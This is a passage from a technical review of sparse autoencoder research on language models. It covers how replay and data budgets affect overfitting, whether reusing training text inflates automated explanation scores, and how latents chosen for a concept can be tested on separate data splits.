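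They fixed the total number of activations each SAE processed, counting repeats, at 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion. Within each total, they varied the number of distinct activations, from the full amount used once down to 1/128 of it used 128 times. They repeated this for SAEs with roughly 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 latents, for a total of 96 runs. All were BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 32 active latents per token. They trained the SAEs on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and measured explained variance on a million tokens kept out of every stored set.

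Training repeatedly on a very small set made reconstruction of held-out tokens much worse. At the lowest total number of training activations, an SAE with 16,000 latents reached a held-out explained variance of 0.639 with fresh data, but only 0.580 after 128 passes over a million activations. Extra latents helped little without extra data. Increasing the number to 64,000 raised explained variance to 0.665 with fresh data, but only to 0.586 with the million activations.

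The drop of 0.059 is probably a lower limit on the gap between training data and new data. The team didn't report how well the SAEs reconstructed their own stored sets, but an SAE trained only on the same million activations should reconstruct them at least as well as another SAE reconstructs an endless stream. Its training score would then be at least 0.639, against 0.580 on new tokens.

This is much worse than the regression formula predicts. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, so the SAE has 134 million weights and the million activations contain 4.1 billion numbers. The error on new data should then rise by 3.3 per cent of the unexplained variance, which is 0.012. The actual increase was about five times that, probably in part because neighbouring tokens are not independent examples. Koriagin and colleagues also point to features that are missing from the stored set. If a feature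 occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, a set of $U$ independent tokens misses it with probability $(1-p)^U$. A one-in-a-million feature has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a million tokens, and more passes over the same tokens won't add it. With 20 million tokens, the chance is about two in a billion.

With a larger stored set, repetition almost stopped mattering. The team called a set sufficient when its score was within 0.005 of the best score for that SAE size and total. At the total of 1.28 billion, these were the smallest sufficient sets among the sizes they tried:

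| Latents | Best held-out explained variance | Distinct activations needed | Passes over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 |

The requirement works out to about 1,200 distinct activations per latent. If half of the gap between the training and held-out scores comes from a worse held-out score, as in least-squares regression, a loss of 0.005 on new data corresponds to a gap of about 0.01.

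To describe all the runs at once, the team borrowed a formula from research on language models trained on repeated text. It converts $U$ activations, each repeated $R$ times after the first use, into an equivalent number of fresh ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\Big[1 + R^*\big(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\big)\Big]$$

Here $R^*$ sets how quickly repeated data becomes less useful. Its fitted value is about 24 for 16,000 latents and 8 for 128,000, so wide SAEs benefit less from repetition. For the narrow SAE, using a million activations 128 times was equivalent to using about 25 million fresh ones once, and ten passes over a dataset are equivalent to one pass over about 8.5 times as much fresh data. If the same held for older ReLU SAEs, which the team did not test, the eight passes used for Gao and colleagues' baselines and the ten used for Cunningham and colleagues' main SAEs made reconstruction of new text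 only slightly worse than fresh data would have.

The levelling-off appeared at other layers of Llama, in three sizes of Qwen3, and with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. It also appeared on mathematical text and Python code, where 80 million and 40 million activations, respectively, were enough for 32,000 latents. On SAEBench, concept probing and automated interpretability changed little with the size of the set, but absorption got worse with more distinct data in the two wider SAEs tested.

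The team ran each setting only once, so differences of a few thousandths may be due to chance. According to its own checklist, the paper does not fully specify how the team made the splits. If the held-out tokens came from the same documents as some of the training tokens, the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

### Cutting the data from 500 million tokens to 5 million

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) looked at individual latents as well as the average score. They trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They trained the reference SAEs on 500 million tokens of FineWeb. For the smaller budgets, they kept a random 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the generated activations (5, 25 or 50 million).

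The team then paired each latent in a small-budget SAE with one latent in the reference SAE, choosing the pairs that maximized total cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A latent counted as strictly matched if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were above 0.7. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B are below. Loss recovered is for the SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80.

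| Training tokens | Loss recovered | Both pairings choose the same partner | Strictly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| 500 million | 0.987 | (reference) | (reference) |

The SAE trained on 5 million tokens, a hundredth of the reference SAE's data, had nearly the same loss recovered, but small differences in this measure can matter. It failed to recover 2.1 per cent of the range between the model's normal loss and the zero baseline, compared with 1.3 per cent for the reference, so it increased the model's loss by about 60 per cent more than the reference did. Both SAEs were tested on new text, so the comparison measures the effect of more training data, not the gap between training text and new text.

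The latents changed far more than the average did. At the smallest budget, only one in 45 strictly matched a latent in the reference SAE. Strict matches also rose with more data in the other models. Between 5 and 50 million tokens, the share for BatchTopK went from 1.1 to 18.2 per cent on Qwen3-8B and from 1.7 to 14.9 per cent on Pythia-160M. There are two reasons not to conclude from this that the unmatched latents had fitted quirks of a small sample.

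The first is the lack of a baseline. Even when trained on the same data, large SAEs with different seeds share only about 30 per cent of their latents, a figure that *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) cites from Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). A match of 28.9 per cent might therefore be close to the most anyone could expect.

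Even that comparison is shaky, because the runs of Ghosh and colleagues seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs printed as examples, the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other), which would hardly happen by chance among thousands of latents. Starting from the same weights makes two SAEs more likely to agree. It could also inflate the number of matches, because dead latents stay where they started and so match perfectly unless the researchers exclude them. This may partly explain why ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B already had 28.4 per cent strict matches at 5 million tokens.

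The length of training is the other difficulty. Ghosh and colleagues write that each selected activation enters training once and that they fixed the number of optimization steps across budgets. With their batch size of 2,048, these statements cannot both be true, because one pass takes 244,141 steps over 500 million activations but 2,441 over 5 million. Training for 244,141 steps on 5 million activations would use each one about 100 times.

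The training recipe raises the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 5,000 steps. If the rise is linear, a run of 2,441 steps would end at about half the full penalty. In the paper's results for ReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, halving the penalty from 0.06 to 0.03 raises L0 from 84 to 271. But with the penalty at 0.06, L0 was almost the same at 5 million tokens (83.4) as at 500 million (84.0). This suggests that either the small-budget runs lasted longer than one pass or the team shortened the warm-up.

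If the runs repeated their data, the study is a second test of replay, and its result is reassuring about average performance, since an SAE recovered 97.9 per cent of the loss on new text after about 100 passes. If the runs didn't repeat their data, the small-budget SAEs had a hundredth of the training steps as well as a hundredth of the data, and their latents may differ from the reference simply because training stopped early.

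The study also compared random selection with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens, this method reduced the loss-recovered score from 0.979 to 0.951, more than three times the drop from discarding 99 per cent of the data at random. The activation vectors it picked were on average 29 per cent longer than those in the full stream. A training set that differs in kind from the test text can therefore lower the score more than a small training set does.

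### Small datasets and many passes

Overfitting is easiest to see when an SAE trains on very little data. *Successor Heads* (2023), by Gould, Ong and colleagues, is one of the few SAE papers to describe it plainly. They studied how language models represent sequences such as numbers, days and months. They trained an SAE with 512 latents for 100 passes over single tokens, mainly the numbers from 0 to 500 with and without a leading space, which is about two number tokens per latent. They kept 10 per cent of the tokens for validation. They would have preferred a better balance between numbers and words, but that meant discarding numbers, and "without enough data, the SAE fails to generalize to the validation set".

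*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) trained SAEs for 500 passes on 10 examples from a collection of 500. Each example supplied a vector for every attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in the model. A reader could learn almost nothing from a reconstruction score on those 10 examples about how well the SAEs reconstruct the other 490.

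An SAE can train for many passes over the same data and still reconstruct new data almost as well. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 latents for 100 passes on activations from pictures of aircraft, and it explained 99.78 per cent of the variance on a separate test split. Explained variance cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the training score was at most 0.22 percentage points higher. The high test score might also mean that the sparsity penalty was weak. An SAE that uses many latents at once can nearly copy its input, whether or not the image was in the training data.

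Researchers can also use held-out data to limit overfitting while the SAE trains. *Base Models Know How to Reason* trained a tiny SAE with 15 latents on sentences and stopped early, after 17 to 35 passes through the data, depending on the seed. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trained on a billion tokens and kept separate validation and test sets of about 25,000 pairs of text chunks each. It used the validation set, not the test set, to choose among saved versions of each SAE.

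Earlier practice was looser. The blog post *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* describes a fixed test batch of 100, with sequences of 128 tokens. The post says that the batch should have been larger, but that this probably wouldn't have changed the conclusions much. That seems right for average loss, but if the batch held 100 sequences, it had only 12,800 tokens, and a latent that fires on one token in ten thousand would fire about once. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed determined both the starting weights and the samples for training and evaluation, and the results were similar for two seeds. This is some evidence that average scores do not depend much on the sample, but it does not compare a single SAE's scores on training data and new data.

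### When latents look overfitted but aren't

An SAE can learn odd, narrow latents for reasons other than overfitting. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, trained SAEs on the name-completion task that Cunningham and colleagues also used, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model's activations carry information about which name came first, which two latents could represent because there are only two possibilities. The SAEs often used ten or more latents, each of which fired on a small subset of the sentences and had no clear meaning.

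This looks like memorization of groups of training sentences. To test that explanation, the team compared SAEs trained on the same dataset with different seeds, and SAEs trained on different datasets. If each small group reflected only the accidents of one run, the latents in different SAEs should be no more alike than expected by chance. They were more alike than that in both comparisons, so the team concluded that overfitting was not the sole cause. Some of the splitting could still be accidental.

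Makelov and colleagues also studied a toy model, in which they replaced the activations with points from two round clouds, one for each value. The obvious SAE has two latents, one per cloud. They found that an SAE with many suitably scaled random latents achieves a lower total loss, and that such an SAE exists for any strength of the sparsity penalty, even with unlimited data. A plausible reason is that two latents can only point to the centres of the clouds, while additional ones can also capture some of the spread around them. With unlimited data, training data and new data do not differ, so the training loss itself favours the splitting and overfitting cannot explain it. More data or a stricter split would not remove these latents, and they would reappear on held-out text as reliably as on the training text.

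### What theory guarantees

SAEs are a form of dictionary learning, which represents data as sparse combinations of learned directions. Vainsencher and colleagues (2011) and Gribonval and colleagues (2015) developed sample-complexity bounds for dictionary learning. These bounds limit how far the average error on a sample can differ from the average error on new data.

Take one fixed dictionary of $p$ directions in $d$ dimensions, and scale the reconstruction error on each token to lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average error on $m$ independent tokens differs from the true average by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Training chooses the dictionary after looking at the data, so the guarantee has to cover every dictionary at once. Round each of the $dp$ entries to one of $g$ values, which leaves $g^{dp}$ possible dictionaries, and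 add up their chances of failure. To keep the total below $\delta$, it is enough that

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{dp \ln g + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For the Gemma SAE, $dp$ is 37.7 million. With $g = 1{,}000$, the bound on the gap is 0.51 for 500 million tokens and 5.1 for 5 million. The second bound is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.01 would take about 1.3 trillion tokens. In the replay experiments, 20 million activations were enough for an SAE with as many latents and wider activations to come within 0.005 of the best score. The bound is so loose because it has to hold for the worst possible distribution and dictionary.

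It also leaves out much of what SAE researchers care about. It assumes that tokens are independent and that the program finds the best sparse combination for each one, whereas an SAE uses whatever combination its encoder computes. Most importantly, it concerns average error and gives no guarantee for any particular direction, since two dictionaries can have equally small errors without sharing any directions.

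Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows without limit, an SAE trained on a fixed random fraction of it ends up with the same latents as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible solution and that only one set of latents is best, ignoring their order. Nobody knows whether real activations satisfy the second condition, and the disagreement between seeds suggests that at least one of the two fails in practice. The theorem also doesn't specify how much data is enough, so a researcher can't use it to decide whether 5 million tokens will do.

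### The gap for a single latent

None of the studies in this section reports the difference between training data and new data for individual latents. The experiments on replay and on smaller budgets come closest, but they report averages over tokens or similarities between directions. Both measures could miss a memorized latent, because a single latent contributes very little to the average, and a low similarity to the reference SAE could also result from unfinished training or from another reasonable way of decomposing the same activations.

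Measuring the gap for rare latents would also take more held-out text than these studies used. A latent that fires on one token in a million would fire once, on average, in the million held-out tokens that Koriagin and colleagues used.

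## Are the scores of explanations inflated when text is reused?

Scoring explanations on a sparse autoencoder's training text probably inflates the scores very little. The evidence is indirect, because none of the studies in this section compares scores on training text with scores on new text from the same corpus. Other factors, such as which activations are randomly sampled, change the scores much more, and some of them bias the scores even when every example is new.

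### From firings to a score

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced automated interpretability in 2023 to explain single neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted it to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran the subject model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large public corpus, and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) read 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked, and wrote a short explanation. The same model then used only that explanation to predict the latent's behaviour in further passages.

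Bills and colleagues had the model predict a value for every token, which they called simulation. The score is the correlation between the real values $a_i$ and the predicted values $\hat{a}_i$ over all tokens in the scoring passages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Simulation is expensive, so Paulo and colleagues mostly use simpler tests. In detection, the model only judges whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to passages where the latent fires and passages where it is silent:

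$$BA = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of firing passages accepted} + \text{share of silent passages rejected}\big)$$

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Paulo and colleagues use 100 passages on which the latent fires and 100 on which it doesn't, so their ordinary accuracy equals the balanced accuracy. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use ten random passages and only four chosen because the latent fires on them. If the latent is silent on all ten random passages, a judge that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 10/14, or 0.71, but a balanced accuracy of 0.5. A SAEBench score of 0.71 therefore can't be compared with a detection score of 0.71 from Paulo and colleagues.

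### Explanations fitted to the strongest firings

Suppose a latent fires in 1,000 passages. The 100 strongest firings are all in contracts. Of the other 900, 300 are in contracts and 600 are in insurance policies, official forms and similar documents. A model that reads only some of the strongest examples writes the explanation "contracts".

A test of this explanation might use five other strong firings and five silent passages on unrelated topics. The explanation fits all five firings and none of the silent passages, so its balanced accuracy is 1. If the five firings are instead a random sample of all 1,000, about two will be in contracts, and the balanced accuracy drops to ½(2/5 + 1) = 0.7. The correlation drops further, from 1 to 0.5, if each passage is a single token, the latent has the same value at every firing in a test, and the model predicts a high value for contracts and zero for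 everything else.

The score was inflated because the explaining and scoring examples were all strong firings. The five test firings were new to the explaining model, so keeping the two sets separate did not prevent the inflation.

Paulo and colleagues found a real latent like this. Given only its strongest examples, the explaining model wrote that the latent fires on the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. A sample of all its firings also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. On a test set covering every level of strength, the narrow explanation scored 0.74 in detection, and the broader one, written from that sample, scored 0.93. For a latent that fires on descriptions of food, the explanation from the strongest examples did better, scoring 0.89. This latent's weak firings were so varied that including them led the model to write a vague explanation about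 prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

These differences largely cancel out over many latents. The median detection score was 0.72 with the strongest examples and 0.74 with examples of all strengths. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also reports that explanations built from strong examples tend to have higher precision than recall, because they miss many weaker firings.

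### Which data do researchers keep apart?

A study can use different passages to generate explanations and to score them. If it reuses the same passages, an explanation could score well by describing incidental details, such as the names of people in them.

Such overfitting is probably modest, because an explanation of a sentence or two can't hold the details of 40 passages. The number of examples also made little difference in experiments by Paulo and colleagues. Explanations written from 10 examples had a median detection score of 0.71, compared with 0.74 for 40 examples and 0.73 for 60. If explanations depended heavily on quirks of the sample, those written from only 10 examples should have scored much lower on other passages.

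A study can also keep the text for training the SAE apart from the text for scoring. The three best-known procedures differ on both points:

- **Bills and colleagues** scored explanations on held-out examples, according to van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They explained neurons, so there was no SAE training text to keep apart.
- **Paulo and colleagues** describe scoring on different passages from those used for explaining. They trained their Llama SAEs on RedPajama-v2, the corpus they also used for explaining and scoring. Their other SAEs came from Google, which had trained them on different data.
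- **Karvonen and colleagues** build a separate test set for each latent but do not spell out how they prevent overlap with the explaining examples. They take both from The Pile, the corpus on which they trained their SAEs.

A program may not separate the data as its description suggests. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a recent version of delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released. This version resets its random number generator to the same seed before drawing the examples for explanation and again before drawing those for testing. As a result, 10 of the 50 test examples for every latent were also given to the model that wrote the explanations.

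The resulting bias is limited. Suppose all 50 are firing passages and the judge, using a given explanation, would accept 60 per cent of new ones. Even if the judge accepted all ten repeated passages, the share accepted would rise only from 0.60 to 0.68, and balanced accuracy would rise by 0.04. The real effect is probably smaller, since a short explanation rarely fits every passage it was based on.

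### Scoring on the corpus that trained the SAE

The research group EleutherAI trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on 8 billion tokens of The Pile, then recorded how often the latents fired on 10 million tokens from the same corpus. It also scored explanations for more than 7,000 latents by detection, using 100 sequences on which each latent fired and 100 on which it didn't. The average score was 0.72.

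Even if all 10 million tokens had been in the training set, they would have made up only 0.125% of it. If the scoring sequences came from the same sample, requiring 100 firing sequences per latent also excludes the latents most likely to have memorized a few training tokens, because they fire too rarely. A latent with 100 firing sequences must fire at least 100 times in 10 million tokens, and at that rate it would have fired about 80,000 times during training.

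Memorization would not necessarily raise explanation scores. A latent that had memorized five unrelated tokens would be hard to explain, so including it would lower the average score on training text. On new text it would never fire, so it would drop out of the average. A latent that had memorized several copies of the same licence would instead raise the average on training text, because "text of this licence" is an easy explanation to write and to test.

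Paulo and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of corpus reuse. They explained and scored latents from a Google SAE with 131,000 latents, once on RedPajama-v2 and once on The Pile, which they consider closer to the SAE's training data. The median detection score was 0.74 on RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 on The Pile. They concluded that using the training corpus doesn't matter much.

The difference is in the direction expected if reuse inflated scores, but with roughly 500 latents, a gap of 0.02 between medians could easily be due to chance. The two corpora also contain different kinds of text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having trained on the text. The choice of corpus had a larger effect on how many latents could be scored, since 15 per cent never fired on the RedPajama-v2 sample, compared with 1 per cent on The Pile.

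### The luck of the draw

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the latent. They used SAEs trained on two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active latents in each experiment. They varied the corpus, the random draw of firing examples, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation, one at a time. Their main measure is the intraclass correlation:

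$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of stable differences between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single latent's score across conditions. The ICC is 1 if every latent's score stays the same across conditions and near 0 if the scores are mostly noise.

| What varied | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus |
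|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Explaining model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Drawing a new random sample from the same corpus reshuffled individual latents' scores almost completely. Some of this is sampling noise. If an explanation fits 70 per cent of a latent's firings, the share it fits in a sample of ten firings has a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.05 in a sample of 100. Averages over all latents varied less. On Pythia, the mean detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora, although the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705.

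The noise matters most when a researcher uses scores to pick latents. An ICC is roughly the correlation between a latent's scores on two draws. With the Pythia value for detection, a latent that scores 0.20 above average on one draw should score only about 0.04 above average on the next. If a researcher picks that latent for its high score and reports the same score, the reported score will be about 0.16 too high. This is the selection effect again, and scoring the chosen latent on a fresh draw would remove it.

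Lists of top latents are unstable for the same reason. Purity scores test whether a latent's strong firings are limited to one concept. Under new draws, the top ten latents by detection, simulation or purity score overlapped about as much as two random lists would, which is fewer than one shared latent on average for a pool of 250.

Van der Ben and colleagues also conclude that these choices together account for more of the variance than the SAE's design does. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent and the SAE's design for less than 7 per cent. They caution that the percentages are approximate and that they used only one scoring model and one layer per subject model.

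### Scores that need no explanation

Chen found that simple rules could match or beat language models on the same test items without using the explanation or the text. So although a high score normally suggests that the explanation is good, it may not be reliable evidence of that.

Neuronpedia, a website that stores explanations and scores for latents, has fuzzing tests for an SAE on GPT-2 small. The tests use 17-token passages cut around the point where the latent fires most strongly, and in 91.3 per cent of the firing examples that point is the middle token. The tests mark the firing tokens in these examples and arbitrary tokens in the silent ones. Over 500 randomly chosen latents, a rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while language models that had read the explanations averaged 0.838.

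Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code, partly by inferring which version Neuronpedia used. When Chen instead placed the marks in silent examples at random, the rule's accuracy was 0.880. A rule based only on the number of marks, not their positions, reached 0.969.

The same weakness affects simulation. Suppose a test has 25 passages of 17 tokens, and the latent fires with equal strength on the middle token of 20 of them and nowhere else. Always predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the others gives a correlation of

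$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \pi}{1 - \pi + \kappa^2}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of tokens in the middle position (1/17) and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the middle tokens' values divided by their mean (here 0.5). The result is 0.89. On the real Neuronpedia passages, which are less tidy, this prediction averaged 0.732.

Ordinary held-out data wouldn't reveal the problem. Chen trained a small network on passages from 360 latents and tested it on passages from 100 others. It scored 0.526 with explanations, but still scored 0.438 without them because the new latents' passages had the same layout as the training passages. When Chen tested the version that used explanations on passages cut from natural text at random positions, its score fell to 0.193.

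Language models don't necessarily use these shortcuts. Chen tested a commercial scoring model on the random-position passages, where guessing a fixed position scores near zero. The model reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so it was using the explanations. It scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored passages, but the two sets also differ in length and in the mix of firing and silent text, so the middle-token pattern may not account for the whole difference. The ranking of the 49 latents was similar on both sets (a rank correlation of 0.73), and Chen did not find that the shortcut had reordered them.

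The table puts these effects next to the one comparison that bears on corpus reuse.

| What changed | Score | Values |
|---|---|---|
| From RedPajama-v2 to The Pile, closer to the SAE's training data (Paulo and colleagues) | Detection, median | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| From the strongest explaining examples to all strengths (Paulo and colleagues) | Detection, median | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| From an explaining model with 8 billion parameters to one with 70 billion (Paulo and colleagues) | Detection, median | 0.70 to 0.74 |
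| Four different corpora, Pythia (van der Ben and colleagues) | Simulation, mean | 0.567 to 0.705 |
| From random-position passages to Neuronpedia's stored ones (Chen) | Simulation, mean | 0.331 to 0.478 |

Detection and simulation scores are on different scales, so only the first three rows are directly comparable. In those rows, moving closer to the training data affected scores no more than changing the explaining examples did, and half as much as changing the explaining model did.

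### Leaving out the explanation

An explanation can score low because the latent has no clear pattern or because the explaining model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the explanation. Their judge sees four passages on which a latent fires and one on which it doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

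Across 105 latents, people correctly identified the odd passage 64 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent of the time for the strongest firings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. The test also highlights random tokens in the odd passage, about as many as the latent typically fires on in the other passages, to make it harder to spot by its format.

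Because the method uses no explanation, it needs no examples for writing one, and so has none to keep separate from the scoring examples. Its passages still come from the corpus used to train the SAE, so it doesn't address that reuse. Paulo and Belrose did separate data when they fine-tuned a small model for a cheaper version of the test. They trained it on latents from a network they didn't otherwise study, so that the model would be less likely to have seen the test passages.

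### Feature sensitivity

In all the tests so far, the firing passages come from places where the latent fired, so the tests can overlook a latent that often fails to fire when it should. Suppose a latent fires on half of all mentions of watermelons. Every firing passage mentions watermelons, and a random sample of silent passages almost never does. The explanation "watermelons" gets a perfect score, even though the latent doesn't fire on half of the mentions.

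Detection estimates how often the explanation fits when the latent fires. Sensitivity is the reverse:

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{latent fires} \mid \text{text resembles its firing examples})$$

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimate a latent's sensitivity using newly written text. For each latent, they collect 15 examples of it firing from 2 million tokens, including the 10 strongest, and cut each to a short snippet around the firing token. GPT-4.1-mini then writes 10 texts similar to the snippets, without seeing an explanation of the latent. The sensitivity score is the share of these texts on which the latent fires.

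They applied this to a Google SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled latents, 2,061 had enough firing examples and still fired on at least 90 per cent of their own shortened snippets. Most of these had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth.

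Ten texts per latent is a small sample, so some of these low scores may be due to chance. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 of them would fire on five texts or fewer by chance. Almost none would fire on two or fewer, so chance can't explain the 23 that did.

To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare 62 that had failed to activate a latent against real examples for that latent, without telling them which texts were generated. The judges called 79 per cent of these texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent of real passages that had activated the latent. The generated texts also weren't copies, since they shared a run of five or more tokens with a real example 3.1 per cent of the time, slightly less often than two real examples did with each other.

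Sensitivity is a useful check on memorization because the SAE is unlikely to have trained on the new texts. But low sensitivity can also have other causes, such as absorption. Text written by a language model may also differ from the SAE's training text in ways that human judges don't notice.

Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, across seven SAE designs. The test excludes more latents as SAEs get wider, from 51 per cent in Google's SAEs with 65,000 latents to 79 per cent in those with a million. A latent needs 15 firing examples in 2 million tokens to qualify, or about one per 130,000 tokens, so the test leaves out the rarely firing latents for which memorization is most likely.

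## How can latents be chosen for a concept and then tested fairly?

Researchers often start with a concept, such as legal text, and look for latents that track it, whereas automated interpretability starts with a latent and looks for a description of it. Choosing latents on one set of labelled examples and testing them on another removes the selection effect, but it can't show that the subject model uses a latent in the way its correlations suggest. The experiments below suggest that this is often a bigger problem than the selection effect.

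### Rank, keep and test

The usual procedure begins with some examples that contain the concept and some that don't. Researchers run the subject model and the SAE on all of them and score every latent on how well it separates the two groups. A common score is the difference between the latent's mean values in the two groups:

$$d_j = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} f_j(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} f_j(x_i)$$

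Here $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ contains the concept and 0 if not, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of examples with and without the concept. Researchers keep the latents with the largest differences, from one to a few dozen. They then train a probe on those latents, ablate them (set them to zero while the subject model runs) or steer with them (add a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation).

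Ranking thousands of latents on the same labels creates a selection effect, so researchers should test the chosen latents on examples that they didn't use for ranking. They should also use the ranking examples, not the test examples, for any other choice they make by looking at results, such as the layer, the number of latents or the steering strength.

Ranking latents by correlation and then ablating them on the same prompts can make unrelated latents seem to matter for a concept, even though the two steps measure different things. This is because ablating a latent changes the output only on prompts where the latent fires. Suppose 500 of 1,000 prompts are about law, and a latent unrelated to law fires on ten of them. There is about a 1 per cent chance that nine or more of those ten are about law, so among a thousand such latents, about eleven will look like law latents. If ablating one of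 them does equal damage wherever it fires, the average damage will be at least nine times as high on law prompts as on the others. On new prompts, the two averages would be about equal.

### Sparse probing with three sets

A sparse probe is a classifier that detects a concept from a handful of latents. Building one properly takes three sets of examples. Researchers rank the latents on the training set, keep the top $k$ and fit the classifier to them. They use the validation set to compare probes with different values of $k$, layers or SAEs. They use the test set only to score the probe they choose.

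In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used sparse probing to test whether SAEs help with a practical task. They compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary classifiers on the same activations, in conditions where a good set of concepts ought to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ in kind from the training data. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, the second test score should be higher.

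Choosing the best method on the test set would have made the SAE probes look helpful even if they added nothing. Suppose five ordinary methods and five SAE probes all have a true AUC of 0.90, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the five ordinary scores would average 0.923 and the best of all ten would average 0.931, so adding the SAE probes would appear to raise the AUC by 0.008. If the choice were made on validation data, the test score would average 0.90 with or without the SAE probes. In practice the false gain would be smaller, because all the methods are tested on the same examples and their errors are correlated.

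Adding SAE probes didn't consistently improve the results. Kantamneni and Engels first announced the work in a blog post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They later changed their conclusion because of a stronger baseline, not a better data split. They changed the title and wrote that ordinary logistic regression did as well, even on the case studies that had excited them most.

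### Ablation on a third split

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) split 1,200 sequences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into three separate sets, using 60 per cent to train the SAEs, 20 per cent to assign concepts to latents and 20 per cent to test those concepts by ablation. The team trained four TopK SAEs with 6,144 or 8,192 latents, on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The training set was very small, with fewer than one sequence for every eight latents.

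A concept here is simply the next token in the text. The team gave each latent the token with the highest enrichment:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{P(\text{next token is } C \mid \text{latent fires})}{P(\text{next token is } C)}$$

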